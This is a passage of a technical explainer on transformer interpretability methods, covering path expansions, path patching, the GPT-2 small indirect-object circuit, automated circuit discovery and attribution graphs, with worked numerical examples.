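- Rescaling changes the function, because GELU(2) is 1.95 while 2 × GELU(1) is 1.68. The path norm is then no longer the same for all networks that compute the same function in this way.

Lebeurrier and colleagues found that rescaling approximately preserves the output of networks that use GELU or SiLU, a similar smooth function, and that PathCond still speeds up training in these networks. They leave transformers to future work.

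The mismatch between g and the slope also makes the path terms ambiguous. Suppose a GELU neuron receives +2 along one path and −1 along another, so z = 1 and the output is 0.84. Multiplying each part by g gives 1.68 and −0.84. Multiplying by the slope gives 2.17 and −1.08, plus a remainder of −0.24 that belongs to neither path. Both sets of terms add up exactly to the output, so completeness isn't enough to determine which set to use. For an active ReLU neuron, the recorded switch and the slope are both one, so the two methods give the same terms.

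## GPT-2 small: following single paths through nonlinear layers

Recording an MLP layer's switches makes its path terms add up to its output, but only on the text where we recorded them. To learn how a model uses part of a prompt, we usually want to change that part, which may change the switches too. The expansion can then fail at any neuron that receives input along two paths. For example, if a ReLU neuron receives 3 from the embedding and −2 from an earlier attention head, it outputs ReLU(3 − 2) = 1, but applying ReLU to each input separately gives ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) = 3.

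This is an easy mistake to make. In a forum post on transformer circuits, one writer proposed a "residual expansion" for a layer with an attention block followed by an MLP block:

(MLP + Id)(Att + Id) = MLP·Att + MLP + Att + Id

The post extended this to a sum over every chain of components in a deeper transformer. A commenter objected that the MLP can't be split this way because it is nonlinear. The writer agreed, noticed that attention blocks have the same problem, and added a warning to the post. The commenter said we can still unfold the network into a tree of separate paths, as long as we don't claim that the output is their sum. The writer asked what purpose the tree serves if the paths don't sum to the output.

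### Unfolding the network into a tree

The tree is useful for experiments. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, unfold a network with two blocks, f₀ and f₁, whose output is f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x. They give each x its own subscript, which turns the network into a function of four inputs:

f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

Each input now belongs to one path. The direct path starts from x₀, the paths through one block start from x₁ and x₂, and the path through both starts from x₃. There are two copies of f₀ because two later parts of the network use its output. If all four inputs are the same, the output equals the model's. Putting a different text into x₃ alone changes what f₁ receives through f₀ and leaves the other three paths as they were.

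This involves no approximation, but the effects of changing paths separately may not sum to the effect of changing them together. For example, the neuron that receives 3 and −2 might receive 0 and 0 on another text. Changing only the 3 to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, a change of −1. Changing only the −2 to 0 raises the output from 1 to 3, a change of +2. These changes sum to +1, but changing both values lowers the output from 1 to 0, a change of −1.

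### Products of derivatives

An exact sum over paths is possible if we consider only very small changes to the embedding. Near a given input, each block acts like its Jacobian, the matrix of its derivatives. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (2026) writes this out for an attention block with Jacobian A followed by an MLP block with Jacobian M. A small change v in the input changes the output by

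(I + M)(I + A)v = v + Av + Mv + MAv

This is the equation from the forum post, and it is correct here because M is a matrix. Each Jacobian is taken at its block's input in the full run, so M depends on the attention block's output. With more blocks, the paper sorts the paths into four groups: those that skip all the chosen blocks, those that pass only through attention, those that pass only through MLPs, and those that pass through both kinds in any order. To get the total for the last group without listing its paths, we take the full change, subtract what remains with attention blocked and what remains with MLPs blocked, and add back what remains with both blocked.

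For larger changes, the sum is only an estimate. The neuron that receives 3 and −2 has a slope of 1. If the 3 falls to 2.5, the derivative correctly predicts that the output falls by 0.5. If the 3 falls to 1, it predicts an output of −1, but the true output is 0. Replacing one name with another in a prompt is a large change in this sense. Also, because a Jacobian measures sensitivity, a path that contributes a large but constant amount gets a term of zero.

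### Jet expansions

Chen and colleagues look for a sum over paths that isn't limited to small changes. They use jets, which are Taylor polynomials treated as functions. A jet of order k estimates a function from its value and its first k derivatives at one point, called the centre. To split a block's response to x₁ + x₂, they use each part as a centre, estimate the response to the whole sum from each, and take a weighted average:

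f(x₁ + x₂) = w₁ J f(x₁) + w₂ J f(x₂) + remainder

The weights are nonnegative and sum to one. Both jets estimate the same quantity, so their weighted average does too, and each term in the average belongs to the path that supplied its centre. Expanding the second block of a two-block network this way, and then the final normalization, gives four paths and a remainder. Repeating this for L blocks gives 2ᴸ paths.

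For the neuron that receives 3 and −2, a jet of order zero is the ReLU's value at the centre, which is 3 for the first part and 0 for the second. With equal weights, the average is 1.5 and the remainder is −0.5. A jet of order one also follows the slope from the centre to the true input, which is 1. This gives 3 − 2 = 1 from the first centre and 0 from the second, so the average is 0.5 and the remainder is +0.5. (The theory assumes smooth functions, and the ReLU has a kink only at 0, away from both centres.) The order-zero terms are separate but give a crude estimate, while each order-one term depends on the whole sum. The paths at order one are therefore less separate than the notation makes them look.

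The result also depends on the weights. Order zero with weights of 1/3 and 2/3 gives exactly 1, with no remainder. Chen and colleagues can choose the weights for each input to minimize the remainder, but a close match then partly reflects the fitting. They describe jet expansions as ways of rewriting a network and don't claim that the expansions approximate it in any strict sense. They also leave the order of the jets and the method of choosing weights to the user.

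The logit lens is an older method that applies the final normalization and unembedding to the residual stream at an intermediate layer. It is an order-zero expansion with that stream as its only centre. Chen and colleagues generalized it to higher orders and to the outputs of separate blocks. On 100 sentences, the average cosine similarity between the logits of these expansions and those of several GPT models was high, often close to 1, though it varied with model family and size. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two vectors, so it would not detect an error that scaled all the logits equally.

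A jet path that skips every attention block depends only on the current token, so Chen and colleagues could evaluate it for the whole vocabulary without any input text and list the pairs of tokens it favours. In the language model OLMo-7B, a path through one MLP layer promoted the suffix "-ing". Chen and colleagues also used paths through single attention heads to find patterns of three tokens, then ablated the heads to check their roles. The relevant logits fell in every case, but by only 0.0001 for a head they had linked to phrases such as "into account". They suggest that other components do the same job, and that the paths they chose cover only part of what each component does.

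Chen and colleagues also used token pairs to compare Llama-2-7B with its chat version, which developers had fine-tuned with human feedback. A standard toxicity score fell from 21.25 to 0, but the total probability of a list of toxic pairs fell only from 0.03445 to 0.03377. With the most provocative prompts, the chat model still produced toxic text 84% of the time, compared with 88% for the original. They conclude that fine-tuning hid the toxic knowledge without removing it. The prompts support this more directly than the token pairs, because fine-tuning could have changed longer paths that the pairs don't include.

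### Path patching

Most work on GPT-2 small leaves the nonlinear layers as they are and intervenes on paths. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to measure how one attention head, the sender, affects chosen receivers. A receiver is the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final residual stream. The method needs an original prompt and a comparison prompt, and it takes four runs:

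1. Run the model on the comparison prompt and save the sender's output.
2. Run it on the original prompt and save every head's output.
3. Run it on the original prompt again, using the sender's output from run 1 and all the other heads' outputs from run 2. Recompute the MLP layers and normalization, and save what each receiver would get.
4. Run it on the original prompt once more, giving the receivers what run 3 saved, and recompute everything after them.

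The change in output between runs 2 and 4 measures the sender's effect on the receivers. Run 3 holds the other heads fixed, which blocks every route through them. The MLP outputs can still change, so Wang and colleagues' "direct path" includes routes through MLPs. A head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, counting from zero, has three MLP layers after it, so its direct effect on the logits includes 2³ = 8 routes.

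Run 4 also recomputes the receiving heads' attention patterns. Path patching can therefore detect an early head that affects the output only by changing where a later head attends, which a sum over paths with frozen attention patterns cannot do.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues used the method to study indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name that occurs only once, here "Mary". They generated sentences from 15 templates and measured the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated one. GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to the correct name being about 35 times as likely as the repeated one. The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences.

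Their comparison prompts used the same templates with three unrelated names, so no name occurred twice. They first looked for heads that directly affect the logits, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on back towards the input. Later methods automate this kind of search over edges. The result was a circuit, or set of interacting components, with 26 of the model's 144 heads. Each head has a label giving its layer and its number within the layer, both counted from zero:

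| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend from the last position to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Attend to the second "John" and make the name movers attend less to "John" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
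| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Attend from the second "John" to the token after the first |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Become the main direct influences on the logits, with some S-inhibition heads, when the name movers are missing |

The longest chain has four heads. Previous-token heads affect the keys of induction heads, which affect the values of S-inhibition heads, which affect the queries of name movers. The first and third links change where a later head attends, so no term in an expansion of the logits with frozen attention patterns would contain the whole chain.

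*The Same But Different* (2024) describes path patching as the most widely accepted technique in mechanistic interpretability, but points out that by itself it only identifies important heads. Wang and colleagues used other tests to find out what the heads do. To check that name movers copy names, they multiplied the stream at a name by the head's OV matrix and the unembedding. The name was among the top five tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with those from altered sentences, and found that the heads carry both the identity and the position of the repeated name. Reversing the position information lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, while reversing the identity lowered it only to 1.77.

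The whole circuit was tested by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average over comparison prompts from the same template. The resulting logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's, so the circuit recovered 87% of it. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1, which shows that a good score isn't evidence that a circuit includes everything the model uses.

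Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by removing all three name movers from the model. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads made up for the loss. They then tested whether the circuit and the full model still behaved alike after the same sets of heads were removed from both. They call this property completeness, which differs from the completeness of a sum over paths. The circuit and the model stayed close for random sets and whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst sets found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

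The MLP layers remained active throughout, so the attention heads alone do not account for the 87%. Replacing the first MLP layer's output with its average reversed the sign of the logit difference. Replacing any one of the later MLP layers had little effect, but replacing all of them together gave a logit difference of −1.1. The model therefore depends on at least some of these layers, even though they have no assigned role in the circuit.

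### Testing a set of paths

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues turned path patching into a test for any set of paths in the unfolded tree. The experimenter gives the original text to the paths that are supposed to matter and a comparison text to all the others. If the choice of paths is right, the output should stay the same. Because the other paths all get the same comparison text, identical copies of a component give identical results, which the software can compute once and reuse.

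Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues first tested the explanation of induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model. An explanation scores 100% if its chosen paths reproduce the model's loss on every token, and 0% if they do no better than treating all paths through the induction heads as unimportant. The basic explanation, in which the keys depend on a previous-token head and the queries and values depend only on the token embeddings, scored only 28.2%.

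They then added paths in three steps. Some first-layer heads attend partly to their own position, and the induction heads could read the current token from them as well as from the embedding. Including these paths raised the score to 48.6%. Letting the heads match as many as three tokens of context raised it to 55.2%. Finally, one of the induction heads also made words more likely to recur regardless of what came before them, and including the paths for this raised the score to 73.5%. The basic circuit exists but accounts for a minor part of what these heads do on ordinary text.

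The GPT-2 small experiment used prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-", with numbers from 0 to 100. The model tends to continue with a somewhat larger number. The score was 72.8% when the only attention heads whose paths were treated as important were 8.8 and 9.1, with the MLPs left intact. Including eight heads raised the score to 98.0%.

The comparison text in this experiment always contained another number. Patching head 5.6 left the probability of a numerical continuation at about 88%, while adding random noise to the head's input lowered it to 82.5%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest that the head helps recognize that the token is a number. Path patching would miss this role because the token is a number in both prompts, and the method can measure only the effect of what differs between them.

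### The choice of comparison prompt

The same issue affects the indirect-object circuit. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) patched one head at a time and let everything after it change. Such a patch can insert the head's comparison output into the original run, or its original output into the comparison run. In the neuron example, suppose both inputs are 0 in the comparison run. Removing the 3 from the original run lowers the output by 1, but adding it to the comparison run raises the output by 3.

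Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the difference between the two results, here 1 − 3 = −2, an interaction effect. They prove that the effect is zero if everything after the head is linear apart from a constant, in which case contributions also add up. Otherwise, the effect tends to grow with the distance between the two prompts' activations.

With Wang and colleagues' three-name prompts, the two procedures' rankings of heads had a correlation of 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. When the comparison prompt instead swapped the two names, the correlation in GPT-2 small rose to 0.919, but all four induction heads fell outside the top 26, including head 5.5, which had ranked second with three-name prompts. Swapping the names still leaves a repeated name in the sentence, so it probably changes little of what these heads detect.

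Interactions also explain why replacing the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while replacing those of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit raise the logit difference when the circuit is intact, but lower it when the circuit's outputs are replaced.

The study also found that three of the eight backup heads had about the same effect with or without the name movers, although Wang and colleagues had described these three and a fourth as similar to name movers in 2022. Some of the other backup heads did compensate, such as 10.2, whose effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were removed.

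Researchers usually handle this dependence by making the comparison prompt part of the claim. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues include the distribution of prompt pairs in the hypothesis they test. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, fixes a comparison prompt for every example because this choice largely defines the task. This makes results on the same benchmark comparable, but researchers still have to choose a prompt. In 2026, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* used the three-name prompts for the indirect-object task, while Li and Subramani swapped the names. Another approach, used in Shapley values, averages a path's effect over many settings of the other paths.

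The 87% figure also depends on the measurement method. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) tested ablating heads or edges, using averages or single comparison prompts, and treating token positions separately or together. Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%.

A circuit found for one sentence may not even apply to another of the same kind. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found separate circuits for individual sentences in a task where GPT-2 matches a verb to its subject. Patching a sentence's own circuit moved the prediction in the intended direction, with a score of 0.07, while patching a circuit from another sentence moved it the opposite way, with a score of −0.22.

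Circuits can also differ between models that perform equally well. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that differ from one another only in their random seed. All six were at least 98.9% accurate on the indirect-object task. The researchers looked for the smallest set of heads whose outputs, when inserted from another prompt, usually make the model give that prompt's answer. This set had three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of the other five models. With a stricter threshold of 95%, its size also varied among the five, and in one model it went from two heads to three and back during the second half of training.

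## Pruning the computation graph of small transformers

Wang and colleagues found their 26 heads by hand, working back from the output one group at a time. An automated search cannot score every path in GPT-2 small, which has about 9.5 × 10¹⁶ of them even before we separate token positions, so most search methods score edges instead.

### Edges instead of paths

Any component can feed any later one, so the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. In GPT-2 small, 157 components write to the residual stream: the embedding, 144 heads and 12 MLP layers. Each head reads the stream through three separate inputs (query, key and value), and each MLP layer and the unembedding read it through one. This gives 32,491 edges, each connecting an earlier output to a later input. Doubling the number of layers would give 134,245 edges, about four times as many, but would square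 the number of paths, to about 9 × 10³³.

A drawback of pruning edges is that it can't always isolate a chosen set of paths. Suppose component c receives from a and b and sends to d and e, and only the paths a → c → d and b → c → e matter. Keeping both paths requires all four edges, but those edges also allow a → c → e and b → c → d. Cutting the edge from a to c would remove the unwanted path a → c → e, but also a → c → d, which matters.

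The ambiguity grows quickly with depth. A graph with ten layers of two components each, where every component feeds both components in the next layer, has 36 edges and 1,024 paths, but four well-chosen paths cover every edge. If an edge search keeps the whole graph, we therefore can't tell whether four paths matter or all 1,024 do. We can distinguish these cases with the unfolded tree that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use for path patching, because it contains a separate copy of each component for each path, but the size of the tree grows exponentially with depth.

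### Sweeping back from the output

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced an algorithm called ACDC, which automates the backward search:

1. Start with the full graph and visit the components in reverse order, beginning at the output.
2. At each component, take one incoming edge and replace the signal along it with the signal from a comparison prompt. Edges cut earlier in the sweep keep their replacements.
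3. Measure the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the pruned model. (KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is zero if they are the same.)
4. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold τ, cut the edge permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
5. Repeat for the next edge.

Each test requires running the model again, so one sweep of GPT-2 small can take up to about 32,000 runs, and every new threshold needs another sweep. A sweep can skip components that no longer have a route to the output, so it takes fewer runs when the resulting graph is sparse.

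One test task was to complete a range of years, such as "from 1732 to 17", with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and the edges covered all five component types in the known circuit. This is good evidence that ACDC can replace manual work on this kind of task, though the comparison also depends on how good the manual circuit was.

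Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, used a similar greedy backward search on 10-layer transformers they had trained to convert numbers between bases. The model receives a number N below 1,000, a base B from 2 to 30, and a digit position D, and outputs that digit of N in base B. The search kept about 20% of the edges, where an edge is the attention from one token position to another in one layer. Masking the other edges lowered accuracy from 99.83% to 93.40%. The remaining circuit sent N, B and D to the output positions along mostly separate routes.

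One of the kept routes ran from the position of the digit D to the output. The stream at that position also contained information about N and B: a linear probe, a linear readout fitted to the activations, could recover the quotient N/B^D almost perfectly (R² = 0.96). This made it plausible that the model calculates the quotient there and sends it on. To test this, Darade and Thorat replaced what the output positions read from that position with values from another prompt. If the prompts differed only in N or only in B, the answer never changed. If they differed only in D, the model gave the other prompt's answer 99.84% of the time. The route therefore matters, but paths that bring N or B into it have no measurable effect on the answer.

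### Estimating every edge at once

Edge attribution patching avoids testing edges separately. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) describe it in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. If u is the output of the sending component and L is some measure of the model's behaviour, such as a logit difference, the score of the edge from u to the input v of a later component is

(u_comparison − u_original) · ∂L/∂v

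The first factor is the change patching would make to the signal. The second is the sensitivity of L to a small change in v on the original prompt. Two forward passes, one for each prompt, give the first factor for all the edges, and one backward pass gives the second. The method therefore needs three passes instead of tens of thousands of runs. Syed and colleagues found that it recovered manually identified circuits better than ACDC on average.

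KL divergence can't serve as L here. It is at its minimum when the predictions match the original model's, so its derivatives are all zero there and every edge would score zero.

A similar failure can happen with just two neurons. Let components a and b each output 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the comparison prompt, and let an MLP layer compute

y = ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a + b − 1)

Between these values, y is equal to a + b or 1, whichever is smaller. The output is 1 if either component is on, and 0 if both are off. Suppose a search keeps edges whose effect on y is at least 0.25:

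| Method | Score of a's edge | Score of b's edge | Edges kept | Resulting output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate each edge separately | 0 | 0 | Neither | 0 |
| Ablate in sequence, a first | 0 | 1 | b | 1 |
| Gradient at the original prompt | 0 | 0 | Neither | 0 |
| Gradient averaged between the prompts | 0.5 | 0.5 | Both | 1 |

When either of two edges is enough to keep the output at 1, ablating one alone changes nothing. A search that relies on the effect of ablating each edge alone deletes both and loses the output. ACDC also deletes the first edge, but it then tests the second with the first gone, so it keeps the second. The resulting circuit gives the right output but contains only one of the two equivalent inputs, and the order of the sweep determines which. The backup heads in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit pose the same problem, because they make up for missing name movers.

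The gradient fails because both ReLUs are active at a + b = 2, where their slopes cancel. The last row uses the average slope as a + b rises from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 1/2. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) apply this idea, called integrated gradients, to edge scores, which takes several gradient calculations instead of one. They found that the resulting circuits were more faithful than those from ordinary edge attribution patching, although both kinds overlapped strongly with circuits from earlier patching experiments. Overlap with a known circuit can therefore rank methods differently than faithfulness does.

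### Following a single prediction

Information flow routes, which Ferrando and Voita (2024) introduced in a paper of that name, need no comparison prompt. The method starts at the position where the model makes its prediction and works back through the layers. At each node, the residual stream is a sum of vectors: the stream from the previous block and whatever the current block added, with attention split by head and source position. For a sum y with parts z_j, the method gives each part the score

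max(‖y‖₁ − ‖y − z_j‖₁, 0)

and divides by the total of all the parts' scores. Here ‖ ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. If y = (3, 1) and its parts are (2, 1) and (1, 0), the raw scores are 3 and 1, so the first part gets 75% of the importance and the second gets 25%. The method keeps edges above a threshold and repeats the procedure at the nodes they lead to.

The method gets all its vectors from one forward pass, and Ferrando and Voita report that it can recover known circuits this way. They also applied it to Llama 2 on ordinary text, which doesn't require designing a template.

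The scoring rule has two limitations. It takes the attention weights as given and divides up only what the heads move, so, like a sum over frozen paths, it doesn't explain how those weights were computed. It also handles cancellation badly. If the parts are +9, −8 and +1, as in an earlier example, the total is 2 and only the +1 gets a positive score, so the method would assign all the importance to the smallest part and drop the two large ones.

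An older method, from *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2021), does search for paths. It is applied to BERT, a language model in which each token can attend to both earlier and later ones. A path's influence is the product of the derivatives along it, averaged over inputs between a baseline and the real text. A pattern is the set of all paths that pass through a given list of nodes. The search starts with only an input word and the output, then adds nodes one layer at a time. It chooses the node that carries the most influence, first among token positions and then among heads and skip connections.

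In a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, once the token positions are chosen, a layer-by-layer search compares 13 options in each layer (the 12 heads and the skip connection), or 156 in all, instead of 13¹² paths. Lu and colleagues report that the patterns they found accounted for far more of BERT's performance than explanations based on attention weights or on whole layers. Much of the influence went through skip connections instead of heads. The search can miss the strongest path, because the node with the largest total influence may get that total from many weak paths. Only an exact search is guaranteed to find the strongest path.

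### Which method works best

*MIB*, the 2025 benchmark, compares search methods by how well their circuits reproduce the full model over a range of circuit sizes. Attribution methods and learned masks did best. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients was generally the strongest attribution method. Mask learning uses gradient descent to choose among all the edges at once. Because many edges are missing during training, a learned mask can account for edges that matter only in combination, but each circuit requires its own training run.

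These rankings cover edges and components, not individual paths, and they depend on the comparison prompts and the measure of faithfulness. To find out which method best identifies individual paths, one has to unfold the edges that remain after pruning.

### Decompiling transformers into programs

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) prune the computation graphs of small GPT-2-style models. RASP is a family of programming languages whose operations resemble those of a transformer. In their version, one operation computes attention scores, another uses those scores to average a variable over positions, a third applies a function at each position, and a fourth converts a variable into logits.

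Each path starts from the tokens, the positions or the output of an MLP layer, passes through a sequence of heads, and becomes a variable in the program. The program doesn't freeze anything. It adds up all the terms in a head's attention score before applying the softmax. An MLP layer takes all its incoming variables together as input, and its output starts new paths. Huang and colleagues prove that this program computes exactly the same function as the transformer, as long as a fixed linear operation can replace each layer normalization.

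The program grows exponentially with the number of layers. For two models trained to find the most frequent character in a string, it has 56 lines with one layer of four heads and 16,201,616 lines with four such layers. These counts assume that each MLP layer has been split into separate functions of its incoming variables, an approximation made later in the process. After this split, the number of variables grows tenfold per layer, because each variable can skip the heads or pass through one of the four, and can then skip the MLP or pass through it. Two initial variables become 20,000 after four layers. Most of the lines in the larger program are score terms. In the fourth layer, each head compares 2,000 query variables with 2,000 key variables, which makes 16 million pairs for the four heads.

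To avoid writing all this out, Huang and colleagues prune in three stages and unfold only what remains after each:

1. They prune edges between components, with separate query, key and value inputs for each head. Cutting the edge from one head to another's value input removes every path on which the second head directly follows the first.
2. They unfold the remaining value edges into paths and prune each path separately. They also try to replace each MLP layer with a sum of smaller MLPs that each read only one path.
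3. They expand each attention score into products of a query path and a key path, and prune the products.

Suppose that after the first stage the output receives input only from a second-layer head, whose values come from a first-layer head and the first MLP layer. The second stage splits the edge from this head to the output into two paths, one from each source, so it can delete one and keep the other. If two query paths and two key paths remain for a head, the third stage tests the four query-key products separately.

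All three stages learn masks. Each item has a probability θ of staying in the graph, and training minimizes

KL divergence from the original model + λ · Σθ

A larger λ gives a smaller program. The first two stages replace each deleted signal with a learned vector that is the same for every input, and the third replaces each deleted product with zero. The program can also keep terms that depend only on the key, since a head may attend more to certain tokens whatever the query is. Each stage trains for at most 5,000 steps, and the researchers repeat the process with different values of λ to trade program length against accuracy.

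For both character-counting models, pruning left an equivalent three-line program. It averages the token vectors over the string to get each character's frequency, converts these frequencies directly into logits, and applies a softmax. None of the longer paths in the four-layer model are needed. For copying a string with no repeated tokens, the method recovered the induction circuit.

Huang and colleagues counted a decompilation as successful if the program made the same predictions as the model at every scored position on at least 90% of inputs. The models were trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested on up to 150:

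| Type of task | Tasks where the best model worked on longer inputs | Decompiled | Other tasks | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Among the models that could be decompiled, average agreement was 93% after each of the first two stages and 95% after the third, so the finer pruning did not reduce average agreement. But it could not restore anything that the first stage had wrongly removed. If an edge's paths cancel on the training inputs, the edge may look useless as a whole, and the first stage then removes all its paths before the method examines any of them.

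In five formal languages, decompilation failed even though the models performed well on long inputs. These models stopped performing well when a linear operation replaced layer normalization. Models that failed on long inputs usually needed a dense graph even with their original normalization. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that models generalize to longer inputs when they implement a short program. The comparison supports a correlation in models with at most four layers, each trained on a single task. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a short program, though parts of one might.

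### Four circuits for in-context learning

A two-layer model is small enough to test every edge directly. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* does this for a transformer with one attention head and one MLP per layer. Its graph has 15 edges between blocks, or 23 with attention split into its parts. Given the attention weights and the normalization scale, the second attention layer's value input splits exactly into the embedding, the first attention layer's output and the first MLP's output. The edge list therefore includes some short paths, such as the one from the first MLP through the second attention layer to the output.

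The model's input is a sequence of up to 256 states from a ten-state Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. The training sequences come from K different chains, and the model has to predict each next state without being told which chain is in use. It could memorize the K chains and work out which one produced the sequence, or estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself, which also works for new chains. Either strategy can use the frequencies of single states or of neighbouring pairs.

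These choices give four strategies, and which one the model uses depends on the number of chains K and the stage of training. It first predicts from single-state frequencies. It then begins to memorize if K is below about 94, but with more chains it abruptly starts using pair frequencies to generalize.

To find the circuits, Gibson, Cui and Reddy, who carried out the study, saved the signal along every edge for a batch of 512 sequences. They replaced one signal at a time with its average over the batch and measured the KL divergence from the original predictions. Edges with a normalized effect above 0.25 formed a first version of the circuit. They then ablated all the other edges together and tried adding or removing edges. The refined circuits work as follows:

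| Strategy | Main route through the model |
|---|---|
| Generalize from single states | The first attention layer averages over the sequence, and the first MLP converts the average into a prediction |
| Memorize, using single states | The first attention layer averages over the sequence, and both MLPs combine this with the current state to retrieve a stored chain |
| Generalize from pairs | The first attention layer finds the previous state, the first MLP encodes the pair, and the second attention layer finds earlier occurrences of the current state and reads what followed them |
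| Memorize, using pairs | The first attention layer and MLP encode each pair, the second attention layer averages the codes, and the second MLP combines the average with the current state |

The third circuit is an induction circuit, but its edges differ from the textbook version. In the traced circuit, the second attention layer's queries and keys both run through the first MLP. In the textbook version, the queries come from the embedding and the keys from the first attention layer. The two arrangements can perform the same computation, so knowing the algorithm was not enough to predict the edges.

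In the fourth circuit, the first MLP has to be nonlinear. If the code for a pair were a linear function of its two states, averaging the codes over the sequence would give a combination of single-state frequencies and lose the information about which states occur together. A path expansion without MLP layers would therefore miss the essential step. The researchers also patched the averaged code from a sequence generated by chain B into a sequence from chain A. The model then predicted according to chain B, which is direct evidence that the code identifies the chain.

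The refinement step shows how well single-edge effects identify useful edges, even in a graph this small. Only the first circuit needed no changes. The threshold had missed a useful edge in the second and third circuits, in both cases the path from the first MLP through the second attention layer to the output. It had also included an unnecessary edge in the third and fourth. After these corrections, removing any edge worsened the match with the full model, and adding any one edge improved it only slightly.

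The memorizing circuits come from a model trained on 32 chains. For models that memorized 64 or 128 chains using pairs, the fourth circuit no longer reproduced the predictions well. Adding edges one at a time brought only small improvements, and recovering the performance took significantly more edges. Patching the averaged code still switched the predictions from one chain to another, so these models seem to still use the main route, but they also rely on connections that the small circuit leaves out.

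## Claude 3.5 Haiku: adding up all paths without listing them

Pruning makes a graph readable by deleting edges, at the risk of deleting some that the model uses. An alternative is to start with every edge and calculate in one step the total strength of all the paths between two points. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) took this approach with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from Anthropic, and with an 18-layer research model. Its attribution graphs show how a model arrived at its next token on a single prompt.

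### Making a large model linear

MLP layers are the main obstacle to an exact sum, and their neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLP layers. It has far more units than the MLPs have neurons, but only a few are active at a time. Many of these units, called features, respond to something a person can name, such as the word "digital". A feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Its activation function, JumpReLU, leaves its input unchanged above a learned threshold and returns zero below it.

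The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7%. The best transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with 88 active per token, and an error of 11.5%. Errors build up when the transcoder simply replaces the MLPs, and with this replacement the 18-layer model chose the same next token as before on only half of the test prompts.

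To remove this discrepancy, the researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt. They freeze the attention patterns and normalization denominators, and add an error node to each reconstructed MLP output to supply whatever the transcoder missed. The local replacement model gives exactly the same logits as the original model, but only on that prompt, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out. The logits would match however poorly the transcoders approximated the MLPs, because the error nodes make up the difference.

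### What one edge contains

The graph's nodes are the token embeddings, the active features, the error nodes and the most likely output tokens. A feature at two token positions counts as two nodes. The edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

A_(s→t) = a_s w_(s→t)

where a_s is the source's activation and w_(s→t) is a virtual weight. Between two features, a signal passes only through skip connections and heads with frozen patterns, all of which are linear. The virtual weight is therefore a sum over routes:

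w_(s→t) = Σ_p e_tᵀ π_p d_s

Here d_s is the vector the source writes, e_t is the vector the target uses to read the stream, and π_p is the product of the steps along route p. A step that skips a layer is the identity, and a step through a head is the head's attention weight times its OV matrix. If a feature writes to several layers, the sum includes the routes from each layer.

In a model with 12 heads per layer, two features separated by ten attention layers are connected by 13¹⁰ routes, or about 138 billion, without counting different token positions separately. But a single backward pass from the target sums all these routes and gives the weight of every edge into the target. The researchers stop the gradient at MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalization denominators, so it follows only the linear routes.

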